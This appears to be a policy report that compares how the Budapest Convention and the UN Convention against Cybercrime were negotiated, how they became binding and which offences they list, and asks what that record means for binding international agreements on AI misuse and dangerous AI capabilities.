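# What cybercrime treaty negotiations show about the prospects for binding AI agreements

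## The cybercrime treaties and how a treaty becomes binding

A cybercrime treaty is an agreement in which states promise to make the same computer-related acts crimes under their own laws and to help one another investigate them. There are two large ones. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, produced the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2001. The United Nations adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime (the UN Cybercrime Convention) in December 2024, but it is not yet in force.

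Both treaties took a long time. Donald Piragoff, who negotiated the Budapest Convention for Canada, contributed a memoir to *Convention on Cybercrime*, the Council of Europe's anniversary edition of the text. The Canadian justice department assigned him to computer crime in 1981, twenty years before the treaty opened for signature. The Council of Europe first issued non-binding recommendations, in 1989 on which acts to punish and in 1995 on how to investigate them. It did not assign a committee to write a treaty until 1997. The UN adopted its treaty 23 years after the Budapest Convention opened.

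Hacking and fraud should be among the easier subjects for states to agree on, since hardly any government defends them in public. If states needed decades to agree on those, which binding commitments on AI can they realistically make? The answer depends on what "binding" means, because a state can negotiate, vote for and sign a treaty without yet taking on many legal obligations.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

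The general rules come from a 1969 treaty about treaties, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A document's title does little to determine whether it is a treaty; the test is whether the states intended to create legal rights and duties. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are not creating obligations, yet some declarations are treaties.

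The UN Cybercrime Convention is partway through the usual steps, which makes it a good example to follow.

The first stage was negotiation. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly set up the Ad Hoc Committee, open to all member states, to write the convention. *What is the UN cybercrime treaty and why does it matter?* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the procedure. Talks on the substance began in early 2022, with six sessions planned, half in Vienna and half in New York, each covering different chapters. States were to seek consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds vote, so no single state could veto the text, though a state that lost the vote could still decline to join. The talks were due to finish in early 2024, but the committee did not approve its draft until that August.

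The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, five years after creating the committee. Adoption made the text final but did not oblige any state to carry it out.

By the United Nations' count, 71 states and the European Union signed the treaty in Hanoi in October 2025. Other states can sign in New York until 31 December 2026. A signature alone binds a state to some treaties, but article 64 of this one makes signature subject to ratification. By signing, a state indicates that it intends to ratify. It also takes on one fairly light duty under the Vienna Convention, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. States can remain signatories for a very long time without ratifying. South Africa helped negotiate the Budapest Convention and signed it on the day it opened, but the Council of Europe's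 *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) still listed South Africa as only a signatory in July 2026.

Ratification is the step by which a state consents to be bound. Its government deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, which for the UN cybercrime convention is the UN Secretary-General. Between signing and ratifying, governments have time to win approval at home and change their laws. In the United States the Senate has to consent, and *Senate Treaty Document 108-11* put the Budapest Convention before it. The United States signed that convention in November 2001 and ratified it in 2006. A state that never signed a treaty can accede instead, which has the same legal effect in a single step.

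Even then, the treaty may bind nobody, because it enters into force only on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification or accession (European Commission, *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025, which contains the full text). The EU's own ratification does not count in addition to those of its member states. By October 2026 three states had ratified the treaty (Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam), and it was not yet in force, even for them.

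Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and none of them may use domestic law to justify failing to do so. A state that does not join has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents to them. An AI agreement without the states that host the main developers would therefore not cover most of what it was meant to govern.

A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state. Under article 63, for instance, disputes between parties can eventually go to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of this when it joins, as Qatar did. Qatar also declared that it would not be bound by articles 14 to 16, three of the eleven articles that define crimes. They cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Where a treaty has no specific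 rule on a reservation, the general test is whether the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and it is up to the other states to object. A state that does not object within twelve months, or by the time it joins if that is later, counts as having accepted the reservation.

A supplementary protocol, by contrast, lets willing states go further. It is a treaty attached to the first one, and it binds only the parties that separately join it. To get round a dispute over hate speech, the Budapest drafters left it out of the main text, as the US negotiator Kenneth Harris recalls in the same anniversary edition, and put it in an optional protocol. States have also used protocols to add hard duties to a general framework, as with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which built on a 1985 convention.

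When a treaty covers a technology that changes quickly, the rules for adding to it deserve as much attention as the original text. The UN convention needs 40 parties to enter into force and 60 before they can consider adopting a protocol. Parties cannot propose an amendment until five years after entry into force, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it. Leaving is quicker and requires one year's notice.

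### The three treaties

A Council of Europe expert committee led by the Dutch law professor Henrik Kaspersen drafted the Budapest Convention, and Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part from the start. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the 1989 recommendation had brought national ideas of computer misuse closer together, but the committee's sponsors concluded that only a binding instrument would be effective enough. The committee was due to finish by the end of 1999 but needed another year and three further meetings. The convention contains a common list of nine offences, from illegal access to copyright infringement, as well as powers for police to secure electronic evidence and a system of cooperation between states. It is in force, and 84 states are now parties.

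The UN Cybercrime Convention has the same three parts as the Budapest Convention, but its origin was more contested. The UN talks began with a 2019 resolution, which many Western states opposed. Russia championed it, having long argued that the Budapest Convention threatened state sovereignty. The UN text drops the copyright offence and adds offences for grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering. It also provides for countries to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was used to commit it.

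The Council of Europe AI Convention, whose official title calls it a framework convention, aims to keep activities across the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not a criminal law treaty. The Council's member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a Council of Europe leaflet from mid-2026 listed 21 signatories and only that ratification. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member state, at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from states that are.

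The dates below come from the Council of Europe's *Milestones* for the Budapest Convention, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) for the UN treaty, and Eunews (2024) for the date the AI treaty opened for signature.

| | Text adopted | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 8 November 2001 | 23 November 2001, Budapest | Since 1 July 2004 |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | 24 December 2024 | 25 October 2025, Hanoi | No; needs 40 ratifications or accessions |
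| Council of Europe AI Convention | 17 May 2024 | 5 September 2024, Vilnius | Not as of mid-2026; needs 5 ratifications |

### Misuse and dangerous capabilities

"A binding AI agreement" can mean two quite different things, and the cybercrime record bears on them unequally.

One is a rule against AI misuse, in which a person or group uses an AI system to commit fraud, break into a network or make sexual abuse images. Such a rule would work as the cybercrime treaties do. Article 7 of the UN convention obliges each party to make intentional illegal access a crime in its own law, rather than regulating hackers directly. The national parliament then passes the law, the police and prosecutors apply it, and a court punishes the hacker. Article 18 requires each party to be able to hold companies liable too, though the liability can be civil or administrative. The convention's offences already cover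 some AI misuse. For example, a fraudster who clones a relative's voice to obtain money is using a computer system for what article 13 calls "deception as to factual circumstances", whatever software produced the voice.

The other is a limit on dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of an AI system that could cause mass harm whoever uses it, or if it escapes human control. A state might promise, for example, that nobody on its territory will build a certain kind of system, or release one without testing it first. The promise would have to cover the state's own laboratories and armed forces as well as companies, which it would control through licences or regulation. It would apply even if nobody had committed or intended a crime. A breach would normally come before any harm, so no victim would report it, and other states would need a way to verify compliance. The government that made the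 promise might also be the one that most wanted the capability.

Article 11 of the UN convention requires states to criminalise making or selling a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, even if nobody has used it yet. But the maker must also intend the tool for crime, and parties may enter a reservation to much of the article. A general-purpose AI model that is very good at hacking would probably fall outside it, because its makers designed it mainly for other purposes and did not intend it for crime.

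### What cybercrime can tell a drafter about AI

The comparison is useful partly because private firms hold what governments need. Harris notes that much of the data relevant to cybercrime investigations was, and still is, in the United States. Investigators elsewhere therefore depend on American companies and American law. A treaty cannot oblige the United States to help unless it joins, and it has not signed the UN treaty. AI looks similar because companies hold the models and the records of how people use them. A government that wants to know who misused a model, or what the model can do, must often get the answer from a foreign firm.

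Harm also crosses borders in both fields. The Budapest drafters observed that criminals increasingly act in one country and cause harm in another, while national laws mostly apply only within each country's territory. The same problem arises when someone in one country uses an AI model hosted in a second to defraud a person in a third, but with an additional jurisdiction involved.

The technology also has lawful uses, so drafters cannot ban it outright. They have to distinguish the bad uses by conduct and intent. Article 11, for example, exempts authorised security testing, which can involve the same programs a criminal would use. Anyone drafting a rule on AI models that find software flaws will face the same problem.

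These treaties are a limited precedent mainly because they concern criminals far more than governments. A state that ratifies one promises to pursue hackers but promises very little about its own hacking. Accessing a system or intercepting data is an offence only when done "without right", and article 21 leaves legal defences and the other principles that determine whether conduct is lawful to domestic law. A government can therefore authorise its own agencies to do these things. Chatham House counts state-sponsored actors among the perpetrators of cybercrime, and in those cases a state seeking help under the treaty has to ask the government behind the attack.

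Still, the UN talks produced a text even though they coincided with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many delegates openly doubted that they could negotiate with Russia in good faith. But the text was about catching people most governments want caught. That shared interest probably extends to AI-assisted fraud and child abuse images, but much less clearly to capabilities that governments want for themselves. For those capabilities, the cybercrime record is better evidence of how long treaty-making takes than of what states would be willing to give up.

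## Choosing where to negotiate and who takes part

The sponsor of a treaty has to decide early who will write it. A small group of states with similar laws can draft the text and invite others to join later, or the sponsor can go to the United Nations, where every member state may take part and each has one vote. Governments have tried both routes for cybercrime, and the two texts overlap so much that the routes can be compared.

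The small group was only slightly faster, although speed is the usual argument for negotiating in one. It took about four years to adopt a text, against five at the UN, where the pandemic delayed the start but negotiators could save work by copying from the older treaty. The small group mainly gained control over the content. The drawback is that some large countries have refused ever since to join a treaty they did not help to write.

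### Budapest: draft first, invite later

Of the non-member states that took part in the Budapest talks, the Council of Europe counts only Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States as negotiators. Those four could sign and ratify the convention as members could. Every other non-member state, including South Korea, needs an invitation to join.

*From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) describes how the Council of Europe examines the criminal law, police powers and legal safeguards of a country applying to join its cybercrime convention. All existing parties must then consent, so any one of them can block an applicant, and the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve by a two-thirds majority. The European Commission's *Vorschlag für einen Beschluss des Rates* (2026), a proposal to EU governments, would set criteria for the EU's position on these applications.

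Screening gives parties some assurance that a new partner's laws will work with their own, but it also means outsiders have to ask to join someone else's treaty. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote the complaint that the treaty is "in name and spirit a European convention", and report that some former colonies thought it paid too little attention to sovereignty.

India has made the complaint most plainly. According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project on cyber diplomacy, India considers the treaty discriminatory because it had no part in drafting it, even though Indian law now largely matches the treaty. India also objects to the article on cross-border access to data. Brazil used to make the same complaint about exclusion, but EU Cyber Direct notes that it began the process of joining in December 2019. China is neither a party nor an observer, and consistently supported Russia's attempts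 to start a UN treaty instead.

Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, helped prepare the convention, so it was not left out, but it never signed. From 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against the treaty, citing the same article on cross-border data. South Africa, which signed but never ratified, also had concerns about sovereignty.

So helping to draft a treaty does not guarantee that a state will join, and Brazil shows that a state that did not help draft it can still do so. India's case suggests that countries outside a treaty can adopt its rules. But a country that copies the rules without joining has no right under the treaty to other parties' help with its investigations, which is much of the reason for having a treaty.

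### Russia's campaign and the vote of 2019

Russia spent almost a decade getting UN negotiations started. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, traced the campaign in an October 2025 article strongly critical of Russia. In April 2010 Russia pressed for a cybercrime treaty at a UN crime congress in Salvador, Brazil. As a compromise, states instead set up an expert group to study the question. The group met seven times between 2011 and 2021 and never agreed that a UN treaty was needed.

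In 2017, before the experts had finished their work, Russia presented a full draft convention, first at an event in Vienna and then in a letter to the whole UN membership. It then took the matter to the General Assembly, where it needed only a majority. A 2018 resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on the problems states faced, and a 2019 resolution created the Ad Hoc Committee.

Diplomacy about cyberspace has mostly produced voluntary norms, although Russia and China had long wanted binding rules that gave governments more control (Sukumar and Basu, 2024, *Back to the territorial state*). A committee with a mandate to write a treaty was a rare opening for both countries, which explains why Russia wanted it so much. Just Security argues that Russia had little interest in catching cybercriminals, many of whom it shelters.

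Even if that is right, it does not explain why so many other states agreed. Russia introduced the resolution in early November 2019 with seven co-sponsors, including China, North Korea and Venezuela. The UN General Assembly eventually listed 47 sponsors, including India, Indonesia and South Africa. Russia's delegate said that agreements among "clubs of countries" should give way to an open process, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 50th meeting* (2020). Indonesia's delegate wanted all member states to have an equal part in writing the treaty, and China's delegate spoke of the needs of developing countries.

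The opponents objected mostly to timing and duplication. The EU and Canada thought that existing treaties were adequate and that the expert group should report first. Australia worried about diverting money from practical help. The American delegate said more bluntly that the treaty would be "no more than a stack of paper" without the states that receive most requests for electronic evidence, including the United States.

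Two sets of figures circulate for what happened next, because states voted twice:

- On 18 November 2019 the Assembly's Third Committee, on which every member state sits, approved the resolution by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions.
- On 27 December the General Assembly itself adopted it by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions. The roll call is in the record for the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019).

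Some later accounts confuse the committee and Assembly votes. Khasanova's *Cybercrime Negotiations*, for example, gives the committee's figures as the Assembly's. Of the ten states that voted yes in committee but not in the Assembly in December, seven cast no vote, Bolivia and the Solomon Islands abstained, and only Cabo Verde changed to no, so the difference does not mean that support collapsed between the two votes. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) gives a third count, 85–55–29, which comes from the committee vote on the previous year's resolution.

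Seventy-nine states are about 41% of the UN's membership, which is low for a treaty meant to be universal. Voting yes was also easy, since it committed no one to the eventual text. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that when Russia and France later put forward competing resolutions on cybersecurity, most states supported both, although the two contradicted each other in places.

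### The fight over the voting rule

Delegations next disagreed over how the committee would make decisions. In May 2021 Russia proposed that it seek consensus but otherwise follow the General Assembly's ordinary rules, under which a simple majority settles most questions. Russia presented the text as a compromise worked out with the United States. Other delegations objected that the two had written it in private, and by the day of the debate the United States had turned against it too.

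The two-thirds fallback came from a Brazilian amendment, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. The amendment let the committee decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Before any such vote, the chair would have to inform the committee, on a decision of its officers, that it had exhausted every effort to agree. The Assembly adopted the amendment by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions. The EU and the United States supported it, and China and Cuba opposed it.

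The two-thirds rule mattered because Russia's 2019 resolution had won 57% of the Assembly vote, leaving out abstentions as the rule does. That was enough for a simple majority but well short of two-thirds. If the same states had voted the same way on the treaty, the 60 opponents could have blocked any article they disliked but not passed their own, so both camps had to win over states in the middle. Those states had already shown some independence. Even if all 60 opponents of the 2019 resolution voted for Brazil's amendment, at least 28 other states must have done so too.

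The EU's delegate also supported the amendment because it would stop one or two states from blocking consensus, which proved important in 2024.

### Why the opponents joined, and what they got

If the states that voted no had stayed away, the talks would have gone ahead without them, and the others might have written something much closer to Russia's draft. Khasanova describes the United States as moving from rejection through bargaining to conditional acceptance once it saw that the convention had enough support to continue. Australia also voted against the resolution, but then took an active part in the talks and argued that the new text should "draw heavily" on existing treaties.

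The United States and Europe opposed the Algerian diplomat Faouzia Boumaiza-Mebarki as chair and lost the vote, although Propp and Kennedy-Mayo judge that she proved fair-minded. Her vice-chairs came from 13 countries, including Russia, China and the United States.

Western states did much better on the treaty's content. Just Security found that the core provisions of the final treaty were copied from the Budapest Convention. Negotiators rejected most of Russia's other proposals, including its long list of extra crimes. Western states also obtained human rights safeguards that earlier UN crime treaties lack.

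Pavlova and colleagues argue that by taking part, the United States and its allies legitimised a process they had opposed and put at risk their aim of keeping the Budapest Convention as the main global treaty. They also had to accept further argument over extra crimes, because the General Assembly mandated talks on a supplementary protocol when it adopted the convention. On balance, taking part looks reasonable because a UN treaty of some kind was probably coming anyway, but it looks worse if the protocol brings back what Russia failed to get into the convention.

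### The failure of February 2024 and the agreement of August

The committee was supposed to finish in New York between 29 January and 9 February 2024. According to *Hitting Pause*, a brief for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (Walker and Oliveira, 2024), delegates discussed the hardest questions in closed meetings while the main session moved on to a resolution to accompany the unfinished treaty. In the second week the chair offered a compromise package on human rights, scope and cooperation, but some states responded by proposing entirely new articles. With time running out, the committee suspended the session.

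After two years, the delegates still disagreed about the treaty's title and purpose. One camp wanted it to cover crimes that depend on computers, plus a few others such as online fraud and child sexual abuse material, while the other wanted it to cover almost any crime committed using information technology.

Walker and Oliveira saw three possible outcomes. The General Assembly might approve and fund another session, which would cost about $1 million at a time when the UN was short of cash. The process might lapse. Or a group of states might bypass the committee and take a draft straight to the Assembly, where they would need only a simple majority. This last possibility weakened the protection that the two-thirds rule gave the Western states, because they risked losing control of the text if they blocked the committee for too long.

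The Assembly approved another session, and in August 2024 the committee agreed on the treaty text. Iran, with Russia's support, forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards, the first votes in the negotiation of any UN crime convention, according to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo. Iran lost each vote, with only about twenty states siding with it. If the committee had required strict consensus, Iran alone could have held up the treaty. The Assembly adopted the convention in December without a vote.

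States that were far apart in February agreed by August, which Pavlova and colleagues attribute more to negotiating fatigue than to a convergence of views. Small countries in particular had to pull their few cybercrime specialists off cases, and many also had to staff separate UN talks on cybersecurity. The judgement is informed, but the article does not support it with interviews or documents. One of its authors, Nick Ashton-Hart, had also represented technology companies that campaigned against the treaty.

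Fatigue may well explain the timing, but it explains the content less well, because the text contains some recognisable trades. The title uses the word "cybercrime", which Russia had resisted, but the long subtitle includes the wording Russia wanted about information and communications technology. The list of offences is short, as Western states wished, but states can share electronic evidence about a much wider range of crimes. The protocol also gave the losing side another chance. Negotiators worked around their disagreement about the treaty's purpose, but there is little sign that they resolved it.

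This was quite different from the UN's conventions on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003), which the same UN office hosted. Russia and China broadly supported both, and states approved them by consensus. The conventions now have 192 and 191 parties. The UN can therefore produce a near-universal crime treaty, at least when the major powers are on reasonable terms.

### What happened to the older treaty

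Membership of the Budapest Convention grew while states were negotiating its rival. The figures below count states by the date they formally joined. They come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) and its earlier membership lists and treaty notices up to October 2026.

| | Parties | Joined since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
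| End of 2021 | 66 | |
| End of 2023 | 69 | Brazil, Cameroon, Nigeria |
| End of 2024 | 77 | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador, Fiji, Grenada, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Tunisia |
| End of 2025 | 81 | New Zealand, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Vanuatu |
| October 2026 | 84 | Kazakhstan, Papua New Guinea, Seychelles |

The treaty gained 19 parties in the six years before 2022 and 18 in the nearly five years since, so the overall pace rose only a little, and Just Security is only partly right to call this a surge. Countries outside the Council of Europe, however, had been joining at about two a year and now join at nearly four. Almost all of the Council's own members had joined by the end of 2021, and all 18 newcomers since then are from outside it, which raised the number of outside parties from 21 to 39.

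Of these 18 states, only New Zealand had already sided with the West by voting against Russia's resolution in the UN General Assembly in 2019. Four had voted for it, five had abstained and eight had not voted. Kazakhstan, which joined in October 2026, had co-sponsored the resolution.

It is harder to say how much of this the UN talks caused. Pavlova and colleagues suggest that once the talks were under way, joining Budapest no longer looked like an attempt to block them, so governments could judge it on its practical benefits. That seems plausible, but Western governments were also recruiting new members. The Council of Europe gives applicants priority for training and other technical help, and in 2022 it opened a protocol with faster ways of obtaining evidence. Joining is also slow, since a state needs at least a draft law before it applies, so some of the newcomers may have started before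 the talks did. Brazil began the process in the same month as the Assembly vote.

States are partly split between the two treaties. China and Russia have signed only the UN convention, while the United States declined to sign it and belongs only to Budapest. The UN talks did not create this division, since Russia, China and India had kept out of Budapest for almost two decades before the talks began. Other states have not had to choose. Britain, Brazil and Nigeria are parties to Budapest and also signed the UN convention in Hanoi, which is easier because the treaties share so much wording. The Council of Europe, which wants more states to join its own treaty, expects some to use the UN convention as a step towards joining Budapest.

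On balance, the evidence suggests that the rival process helped the older treaty, or at least did not harm it, but the help came from small and middle-sized countries. Such help would be valuable for a treaty against AI misuse, because each new party leaves one less place where fraudsters can operate safely. A limit on dangerous capabilities depends much more on a few states with advanced developers, above all the United States and China. In 25 years, neither route has produced a cybercrime treaty that binds them both.

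## Deciding which conduct to make a crime

A criminal law treaty needs a list of crimes. The drafter of a cybercrime treaty can limit the list to attacks on computers and the data in them, or can try to cover any crime committed using information technology. *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* (Bannelier, 2023) explains the usual terms for these crimes. "Cyber-dependent" crimes could not exist without computers, while "cyber-enabled" crimes could, but computers make them easier. For example, breaking into a network is cyber-dependent, and selling drugs through an app is cyber-enabled.

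The length of the list of offences matters because each party has to turn every item into national law and then, in general, help other parties investigate it. A long list extends that help to more crimes, but it also includes offences that governments define very differently. People now use a phone or a computer in almost any crime, so a long list has no obvious stopping point.

Neither treaty sticks strictly to the short option. Even the Budapest Convention includes fraud, forgery, child abuse images and copyright infringement, all of which existed before computers. So in practice, countries at the UN argued about how many cyber-enabled crimes to add. Australia's submission, in the United Nations' *Compilation of proposals and contributions submitted by Member States* (2022), proposed including a cyber-enabled crime only if computers had greatly changed its scale, its reach or how easily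 people could commit it. Australia thought online child abuse and online fraud were good candidates. It saw no need to rewrite the law on vandalism or drugs just because the offender had used a computer.

### The argument over the treaty's name

For most of the talks, the choice of which conduct to criminalize was tied to a dispute over two phrases. Western states wanted a convention against "cybercrime", while Russia wanted one on "countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", the wording of the 2019 resolution that created the Ad Hoc Committee.

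Russia argued that its phrase had already settled the scope. In March 2022, its UN mission pointed out that although some states had voted against the 2019 resolution, the General Assembly had adopted the 2021 resolution, which used the same wording, by consensus. The mandate also called for a "comprehensive" convention. *So Close, So Far* (Bannelier and Lostri, 2024) reports that Russia submitted Oxford and Collins dictionary definitions of the word to argue that the treaty had to cover all or many crimes involving the technology.

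Russia had earlier accepted the word "cybercrime". *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, traces the draft to a 2016 forum held under the auspices of the FSB, Russia's security service, where it was called a convention on combating cybercrime. Meduza says the 2017 version was titled "Combating Information Crime", but the UN's English record of the Russian Federation's *Letter dated 11 October 2017* still uses "Cybercrime".

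States also disagreed about the wording of the articles. Those that wanted a narrow treaty preferred "computer data", and those that wanted a wide one preferred "information". Walker (2023) explains in *Still Poles Apart* that the choice mattered because an offence of damaging computer data protects files whatever they contain, whereas the word "information" supports the idea that some information is itself illegal.

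The drafters eventually made the treaty's name matter less by tying its scope to specific articles. In the United Nations' *Consolidated negotiating document on the general provisions and the provisions on criminalization* (2022), the article on scope applied the treaty to either "cybercrime" or "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", with both phrases in square brackets because states had not yet chosen between them. The choice would have helped determine what the treaty covered. The United Nations' *Draft text of the convention* (2023) instead applied the treaty to the offences in articles 6 to 16.

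The final text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), keeps that solution and never defines "cybercrime". It uses Russia's preferred term, "information and communications technology system", but gives it almost the same definition as "computer system" has in the Budapest Convention. The definition of "electronic data" likewise matches Budapest's "computer data". Russia therefore got some of the wording it wanted, with little change to what the offences cover.

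Delegates argued about the convention's title until the end. Most wanted a short one, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, and Russia complained that the secretariat had presented the "cyber" title as already decided.

### The offences side by side

Eight offences appear in both treaties. The table uses the Council of Europe's text of the Budapest Convention and the final UN text.

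| Conduct | Budapest article | UN article | Main difference in the UN text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessing a system without right | 2 | 7 | Almost none |
| Intercepting non-public transmissions | 3 | 8 | Almost none |
| Damaging, deleting or altering data | 4 | 9 | Almost none |
| Seriously hindering a system | 5 | 10 | Almost none |
| Making, selling or possessing hacking tools or passwords for criminal use | 6 | 11 | Adds obtaining them |
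| Forgery | 7 | 12 | Almost none |
| Fraud | 8 | 13 | Adds deceiving a person through a computer system |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 14 | Adds accessing and financing it; may extend to text and audio |
| Copyright infringement | 10 | None | Dropped |
| Grooming a child for a sexual offence | None | 15 | New |
| Sharing intimate images without consent | None | 16 | New |
| Laundering the proceeds of crime | None | 17 | New |

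Article 15 defines grooming as communicating with a child or making arrangements online in order to commit a sexual offence against the child. States may choose whether the offence covers someone who believed they were talking to a child but was talking to an undercover officer. The 2022 document would have required them to cover such cases.

Article 16 requires states to make it a crime to share a sexual image of an adult without that person's consent. It probably does not cover deepfakes, meaning fabricated but realistic images. The 2023 draft covered any "visual recording or representation" of a person, but the final text covers only recordings of scenes that were private at the time, and a deepfake does not record a private scene. States can still outlaw deepfakes under their own laws.

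Both treaties let parties choose whether to criminalise sexual images of children who do not exist. The Budapest Convention covers "realistic images representing a minor", but lets a party opt out of that part. The UN text covers material that depicts or represents anyone under 18, but lets a party limit the offence to an "existing person". Image generators have made this gap much more important than it was in 2001, when the Budapest Convention opened for signature. These articles are technology-neutral, but their definitions still leave out some of what AI can now produce.

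### From 23 offences to 11

Russia's first draft mostly covered acts that existing laws punished, along with spam and phishing. Its second draft, submitted in mid-2021 once the committee existed, was much longer. CCDCOE's *Proposal of United Nations Convention on Countering the Use of Information*, a commentary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, counts 23 offences in it. They included terrorism, extremism, incitement to subversive activity, drug trafficking, counterfeit medicines and encouraging suicide. Belarus, Burundi, China, Nicaragua and Tajikistan joined Russia in putting its proposals to the committee in 2022.

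The draft defined some of these crimes very loosely. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Russia's Vision for a Cybercrime Treaty*, the article on extremism covered "humiliation" through information technology. Another article would have punished creating and using digital data "to mislead the user", which EU Cyber Direct feared a government could use against parody and dissent. Russia also wanted to forbid reservations to many of these offences, so a state could not have joined the treaty without accepting them.

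Other states sent in their own proposals, and by April 2022 the committee had 24 submissions representing 54 states and the EU. Brazil copied most of its proposed hacking offences from the Budapest Convention and credited the source in footnotes. The committee's chair combined the submissions into the November 2022 document, which contained 29 offences. It no longer included the offence on misleading data, but it still covered extremism, subversion, terrorism and the denial of genocide.

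Negotiators made most of the cuts after the January 2023 session in Vienna. Bannelier, who observed the talks, reports that Western and other states strongly opposed the offences of extremism, subversion and terrorism because these terms have no internationally agreed definitions and governments could use the offences against political opponents. Within days, delegates moved these offences from the main session to informal groups. China then proposed a new article on the "dissemination of false information", similar to the earlier proposal on misleading data. A dozen states and the EU opposed it.

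In May 2023 the chair issued a draft with 11 offences, keeping those that seemed "acceptable to the maximum number of delegations". Of the 29 articles in the earlier document, 17 were removed and one more, on theft, was merged with fraud. Political offences were only a small part of the cuts. The chair also removed much less controversial articles on copyright, identity offences, sexual extortion, the stalking of children and obstruction of justice. Some of these overlapped with articles that stayed. For instance, a thief who uses stolen card details will usually also commit fraud.

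Russia did not accept the cuts. In August 2023 its delegation insisted on restoring the provisions on terrorism, extremism, Nazism, suicide, drugs and weapons, as the Russian state news agency TASS reported. In February 2024 it offered what it called a compromise, a single article that listed these crimes and several others without defining any of them, which would have made the text shorter but even vaguer. Opposing states argued that catch-all provisions would leave the treaty's scope unclear and weaken the trust that cooperation depends on. When the chair suggested moving further crimes to a later protocol, Western states disliked the idea, and Russia wanted guarantees that the talks would happen.

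By July 2024 Russia was complaining that the draft "restates the articles of the outdated Budapest Convention" (Russian Federation, *Statement by the Head of the Russian Delegation*, 2024). It wanted a longer list of crimes, arguing that existing agreements on terrorism and trafficking do not help police with crimes that cross borders and are committed anonymously. It cited the attack that March on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, which it said the attackers had prepared using information technology (Russian Federation, 2024).

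The argument has some force because investigators do need foreign data in such cases, but the treaty could help them without making terrorism an offence. The final text lets states share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which would normally include a mass killing, without agreeing on what terrorism is. Under Article 4, if a state has joined another UN treaty that makes something a crime, such as drug trafficking, it must ensure that the act is also a crime when people commit it using information technology. The article specifies that it creates no new offences under the cybercrime convention.

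This may also explain why a long list of offences attracted less support than a broad treaty did. Walker's map of state positions in June 2023 shows the African, Arab and Caribbean groups, India and Singapore joining Russia and China in favouring a wide scope. Many of these governments had no particular objection to an open internet. They mainly wanted technical help and easier cooperation between police forces, much of which they could get without an offence of extremism.

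The final list has the same 11 headings as the 2023 draft. Meduza reported in August 2026 that Russia's government nonetheless planned to send the treaty to parliament for ratification, with reservations, by the end of the year. The content of those reservations was not yet known.

### A security researcher under both treaties

Agreement on the name of a crime can hide much disagreement about what it involves. Illegal access is the least disputed offence in either treaty, but it still causes trouble for people who look for security flaws.

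Suppose a researcher notices that a clinic's booking website shows a patient number in the address bar. She changes the number, and another patient's record appears. She saves nothing and tells the clinic about the flaw. The clinic never gave her permission to test its website.

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention and article 7 of the UN convention require parties to punish intentional access to any part of a computer system "without right". She meant to open the record, and the clinic had not authorised her to see it. Her good motive is irrelevant to the basic offence, so on the face of it she has committed a crime under both treaties. A party may, however, narrow its own law by adding a condition, and her fate depends on which one it picks:

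- If the offence requires her to have got past a security measure, she has a good defence, because changing a number in an address arguably bypasses nothing.
- If it requires an intent to obtain data or some "other dishonest intent", the result is unclear. She was not dishonest, but she did intend to see the record. The UN text adds "or criminal" after "dishonest", which does not help her much.
- If it covers only systems connected to other systems, she has no defence, since the website is online.

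Both treaties mention "authorised testing", but only in the article on hacking tools, and the clinic had not authorised anything. If she had written a small program to try thousands of patient numbers, that article might apply to her too. The article exempts tools that are not meant for committing an offence, so the program's legality would depend on whether the access was legal.

Bannelier and Lostri report that a number of submissions to the UN committee included requests for specific wording on criminal intent and harm, so that states would not punish legitimate security work. The final text lets states decide whether to require dishonest intent, as the Budapest Convention does.

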